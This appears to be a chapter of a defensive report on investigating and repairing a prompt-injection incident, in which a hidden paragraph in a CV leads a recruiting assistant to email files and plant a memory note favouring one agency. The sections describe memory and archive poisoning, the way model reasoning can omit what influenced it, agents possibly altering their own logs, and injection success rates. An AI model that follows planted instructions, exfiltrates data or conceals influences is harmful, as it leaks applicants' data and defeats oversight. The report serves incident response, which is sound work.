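Because the team treats the model as an untrusted component under the execution definition, the team doesn't need to know why the model tried to send the files. The log shows that the recruiter asked for a ranking and that the assistant then called the email tool, which a ranking doesn't require.

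The team switches off the email tool but lets the assistant keep reading CVs. It then narrows the assistant's permissions so that it can email only the firm's own addresses and needs a person's approval for anything else. The team can easily test this repair by repeating the original tool call, which the monitor should block every time, whatever the model does. The same rule will stop a differently worded order in the next CV. The team turns the email tool back on and closes the case.

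The hidden paragraph is still in the archive, though. Whenever a search brings up that CV, the paragraph enters the assistant's context again and can distort a ranking, even if it can't make the assistant send files. A thorough team would treat the saved note as an unauthorised action, delete it and restrict what the assistant can write to memory. But the team would have no obvious reason to review the agency's candidates the assistant has already approved, because approving candidates is within the assistant's permissions.

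### Repairing influence

If an incident is defined by influence, the team looks for the text that steered the assistant and for everything that text affected. The team might notice the problem when candidates from one agency pass far more often than before.

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends copying the evidence before containing the incident. The order matters because resetting the assistant's memory, one of the framework's containment steps, would destroy the note and any record of when the assistant saved it. After making the copies, the team suspends the memory and removes the CV from the archive's search.

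The team has to delete the CV, find every session that included it, and check what the assistant saved in those sessions. Anything the assistant wrote while the hidden paragraph was in its context, including summaries and notes, may carry the instruction forward. In CoSAI's playbook for a poisoned memory, analysts compare suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel the suspicious ones. For a poisoned archive, a person reviews the item and the team rebuilds the search index so that searches stop using the old version.

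The team must then retest the assistant's behaviour, but general tests may miss the problem. CoSAI describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone plants a false record in an agent's memory just by using the agent normally. In one example, the record contains bad reasoning about one patient's treatment and affects the agent only when somebody asks about that patient. The recruiter's firm would have to test the assistant on candidates from the favoured agency, and would need to know how often it approved similar candidates before the attack. The firm should also screen the affected applicants again.

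If the team stops there, the assistant still has permission to email files to strangers. Another candidate could cause the same leak the next day with different wording.

| Stage | Access definition | Execution definition | Influence definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Files sent to an unknown address | An email that the ranking didn't require | Planted text, or a change in who gets approved |
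| Containment | Suspend the account and block the address | Switch off the email tool | Copy the evidence, suspend memory and isolate the CV |
| Removing the cause | Close the entry point and change credentials | Narrow permissions and require approval | Delete the planted text and anything derived from it |
| Recovery | Restore the account | Restore the tool behind the new rule | Rebuild the index, retest and repeat the screening |
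| Closure | No further unauthorised access | The monitor blocks the original call | Approvals return to their earlier pattern |
| Left unrepaired | The assistant's permissions and the planted text | The archived CV and past approvals | Permissions and any exposed credentials |

The firm needs all three repairs, but it should switch off the email tool first, because that stops the leak within minutes and destroys no evidence. Finding all the planted text may take days.

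### The CoSAI and OWASP guides

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. Like the CoSAI framework, it follows NIST's cycle of preparation, detection, containment, removal, recovery and review. Both would cover the recruiter's case, but they organise incidents differently.

CoSAI divides AI security incidents into five kinds: data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Prompt injection is a deployment incident, while gaining administrator access to the servers is an infrastructure incident. OWASP's definition is broader and covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy with no attacker involved. For the response, OWASP groups incidents by target: the AI system, its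 supply chain or an outside company that provides the model.

CoSAI's containment steps depend on the kind of system. A team should reset an assistant's memory if it has one, quarantine the data sources of an assistant that searches documents, and disable an agent's tools.

The guides differ most on removing the cause. CoSAI's removal steps include deleting poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings, the numerical representations used to search the archive. Its playbooks add deleting planted records from an agent's memory. OWASP's removal steps for attacks on AI systems focus on model files, training data, software libraries and access keys. They don't include clearing an agent's memory or its document archive, even though the guide describes attacks on both. A team that followed only those steps could check every model file, find nothing wrong and leave the note in place. However, OWASP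 presents its guide as a supplement to existing procedures.

OWASP is more helpful on past decisions. It tells responders to count the users and important decisions that a malicious output affected. For the recruiter, this would include every candidate the assistant approved or rejected while the note was in its memory. CoSAI asks teams to identify affected users and data, but is less explicit about decisions.

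Neither guide makes detection easy. The first step in CoSAI's prompt injection playbook is to scan for known adversarial templates, and David C's warning about phrase filters applies here, since an attacker can reword an order. OWASP suggests combining phrase matching with checks on meaning and behaviour. One of its sample rules blocks an access key after more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address in ten minutes. This rule could stop an attacker typing prompts into a chatbot, but a single hidden paragraph in a CV wouldn't trigger it.

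### Why an investigator can't just run it again

An investigator who suspects the CV needs the assistant's original output, because giving the assistant the CV again may not reproduce it. CoSAI points out that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input. One reason is that the software usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates.

A few harmless repeats are only weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If the hidden paragraph works 5% of the time, ten separate runs have a 60% chance of showing nothing unusual. The investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. The same calculation applies after the repair, when a team wants to show that the attack no longer works.

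The rerun also has to use the same context, which may no longer exist. The attacker can change a web page after the agent has read it, and the assistant may retrieve different documents on Thursday than it did on Monday. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or while the agent runs, and recommend storing the full context in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* adds that recording the model version makes troubleshooting easier. Without that record, an investigator might unknowingly test a newer model that resists the attack.

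### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the assistant wrote "the CV tells me to forward the files, so I will", the investigator would have a useful lead. But the model generates this text one token at a time, like the rest of its output. The text isn't a log of the computation that produced the answer, and it can leave out something that influenced the result.

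Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates may no longer hold. An order that takes several tool calls to carry out is more complex than a quiz hint, so it may be more likely to show up in the reasoning.

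Written reasoning can still be useful. In the Hugging Face case, it helped METR work out that many agents knew they had no permission to attack the platform. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra and similar models along with their actions. An investigator can reasonably treat a mention of the planted text as evidence that it affected the model, but shouldn't conclude from the lack of a mention that it had no effect.

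To get better evidence, the investigator runs the same task many times with the hidden paragraph and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. If the assistant emails the files only when the paragraph is present, the paragraph is very likely the cause, regardless of what appears in the model's reasoning. This comparison only shows what the paragraph tends to do, so the investigator also needs a log showing that it was in the context on Monday.

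### The records an investigator needs

Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 kinds of information to record about an incident involving an agent. The table groups most of them by what the recruiter's firm would learn from them.

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Messages between the user and the agent, and the agent's reasoning | What the recruiter asked for, and any mention of the hidden orders |
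| Where outside data came from, and which version the agent used | Which CV contained the hidden paragraph |
| Everything the agent read or wrote | When it saved the note, and what else it saved |
| The autonomy the agent had by design, and what it used | Whether anyone should have approved the email, and whether anyone did |
| The tools available, and the exact calls and responses | Which files the agent sent, and where |
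| The agent's identity, its authentication tokens and the chain of delegation | Whose authority it was using |
| The trust boundaries | Whether a CV was allowed to give instructions |
| The other agents involved, and their messages | Whether another agent passed on the order |

An investigator using the access definition could confirm the leak from the tool calls and the mail log. Under the execution definition, the investigator would also need the identity, the permissions and the chain of delegation. Only under the influence definition would the investigator need nearly the whole list, because they have to trace a piece of text from its source to an action or answer.

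CoSAI's shorter list of log attributes includes the prompt, output, retrieved documents, tool calls and model version. It has no separate entry for what an agent writes to memory, although CoSAI's playbook for poisoned memories depends on monitoring changes to memory. A firm that logged only the listed attributes might have trouble finding out when the assistant saved the note.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might get an agent to alter its own logs, so designers should also make sure the agent can't edit them. The logs also contain the hidden paragraph with the attacker's instructions, which could steer another AI system if the firm asks it to summarise the logs. CoSAI recommends considering an isolated environment for AI tools that analyse evidence.

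### How long to keep the records, and what that costs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements along with other high-risk rules, so in December 2026 the recruiter's firm has no duty under the Act to keep such logs.

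Even when the rules apply, they don't guarantee a usable record. The Act doesn't specifically require logs of tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If the assistant saved the note in January and nobody noticed the odd approvals until August, a firm that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the session log needed to explain them.

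However, keeping everything for longer creates a privacy problem. The assistant's context contains names, addresses and work histories, and perhaps a candidate's explanation of a long illness. A full log copies all of this, even for people who had nothing to do with the attack. The GDPR requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need. An intruder who reaches the log could also steal more than the assistant leaked. Authentication tokens are especially risky to store, because a thief might be able to use them. A firm could record a token's identifier instead, which would usually be enough to show whose authority the agent used.

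Pustozerova and colleagues describe balancing forensic value, storage costs and data protection as an open research problem. CoSAI recommends deciding what to keep when designing the system. The recruiter's firm could keep tool calls, memory changes and document versions for a year or more, since these records are relatively small. It could encrypt the full context, let only investigators open it, and delete it sooner unless someone raises an alarm. The firm would then lose some evidence of slow attacks, but it could still identify the document that led to the note.

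### How well models now resist planted instructions

The firm could also try to repair the model itself. It usually can't retrain a model it rents from a provider, but it can switch to one that better resists planted instructions. Developers published a good deal of evidence in 2026 that models were rapidly improving at this.

Many of the figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which measures how often an attacker succeeds on the first attempt and how often at least once in 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for several companies' models. VentureBeat reports an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from OpenAI's own tests.

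| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% on average | – |

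These figures depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded when it was operating a screen. Extra safeguards around the model only reduced the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The firm would need a result for an assistant that reads CVs and sends email, because it may learn very little from a good score in another setting.

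Retries also raise an attacker's chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 17.8% per attempt, the attacker of Opus 4.6 would have had about a 95% chance of success by the 15th attempt. The reported rate was only 78.6% after 200, so the attempts weren't equally likely to succeed. Attacks probably failed nearly every time on some tasks and succeeded easily on others, a difference that an average doesn't show.

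The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence of improvement, but it doesn't establish that the success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers don't choose their methods at random.

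### When the attacker adapts to the repair

Developers often test a defence against existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) used such adaptive attacks to test published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and most of the defences failed. A repair that stops one hidden paragraph may therefore fail after the candidate rewrites it.

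Nasr and colleagues tested defences from 2025 or earlier, so their finding doesn't show that the same attacks would defeat Opus 5. Some newer tests also use attackers that adapt. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rate was 3.77% for indirect attacks, the kind that can arrive in a CV. TechRepublic notes that these rates describe OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

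Passing a retest doesn't prove that the repair works either. A team can test the original paragraph, reworded versions of it and different kinds of document, but not everything an attacker might write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of the model's alignment that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same reasoning applies to an assistant repaired after a prompt injection.

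### What a better model can and can't repair

Low success rates still matter at scale. The online shop in the previous section received 10,000 planted instructions in a month. If they were all as effective as the Gray Swan attacks, a model with a 0.2% attack success rate would still follow about 20 of them. That would be much better than following hundreds, and acceptable if the assistant could only suggest replies for a person to check, but not if each success could send the customer database to a stranger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* similarly describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

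Upgrading the assistant to a better model also leaves the planted note about the agency in its memory unless the firm removes it. The new model might follow the note because it now looks like the firm's own record rather than a stranger's instruction. The firm should therefore clean the memory before copying it to a replacement system.

For harmful actions, the firm therefore has good reason to put its main protection outside the model. A rule that blocks email to unknown addresses works equally well whether the model follows 20% of planted instructions or 0.2%. PYMNTS also mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks where information comes from and uses fixed rules to prevent indirect prompt injection. A more resistant model still helps, because fewer attacks reach the rule and might get through a gap in it.

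The changed answer is harder to protect against, because the assistant may not take any action that a rule could block. The firm can still check some answers without the model. If a job requires a licence, ordinary software can look up the candidate in the official register, and no hidden paragraph can change the result. But no register shows which of two qualified candidates is better, so for that decision the firm has to rely on a resistant model, a clean archive and a recruiter who reads the CVs herself, not just the assistant's summary.
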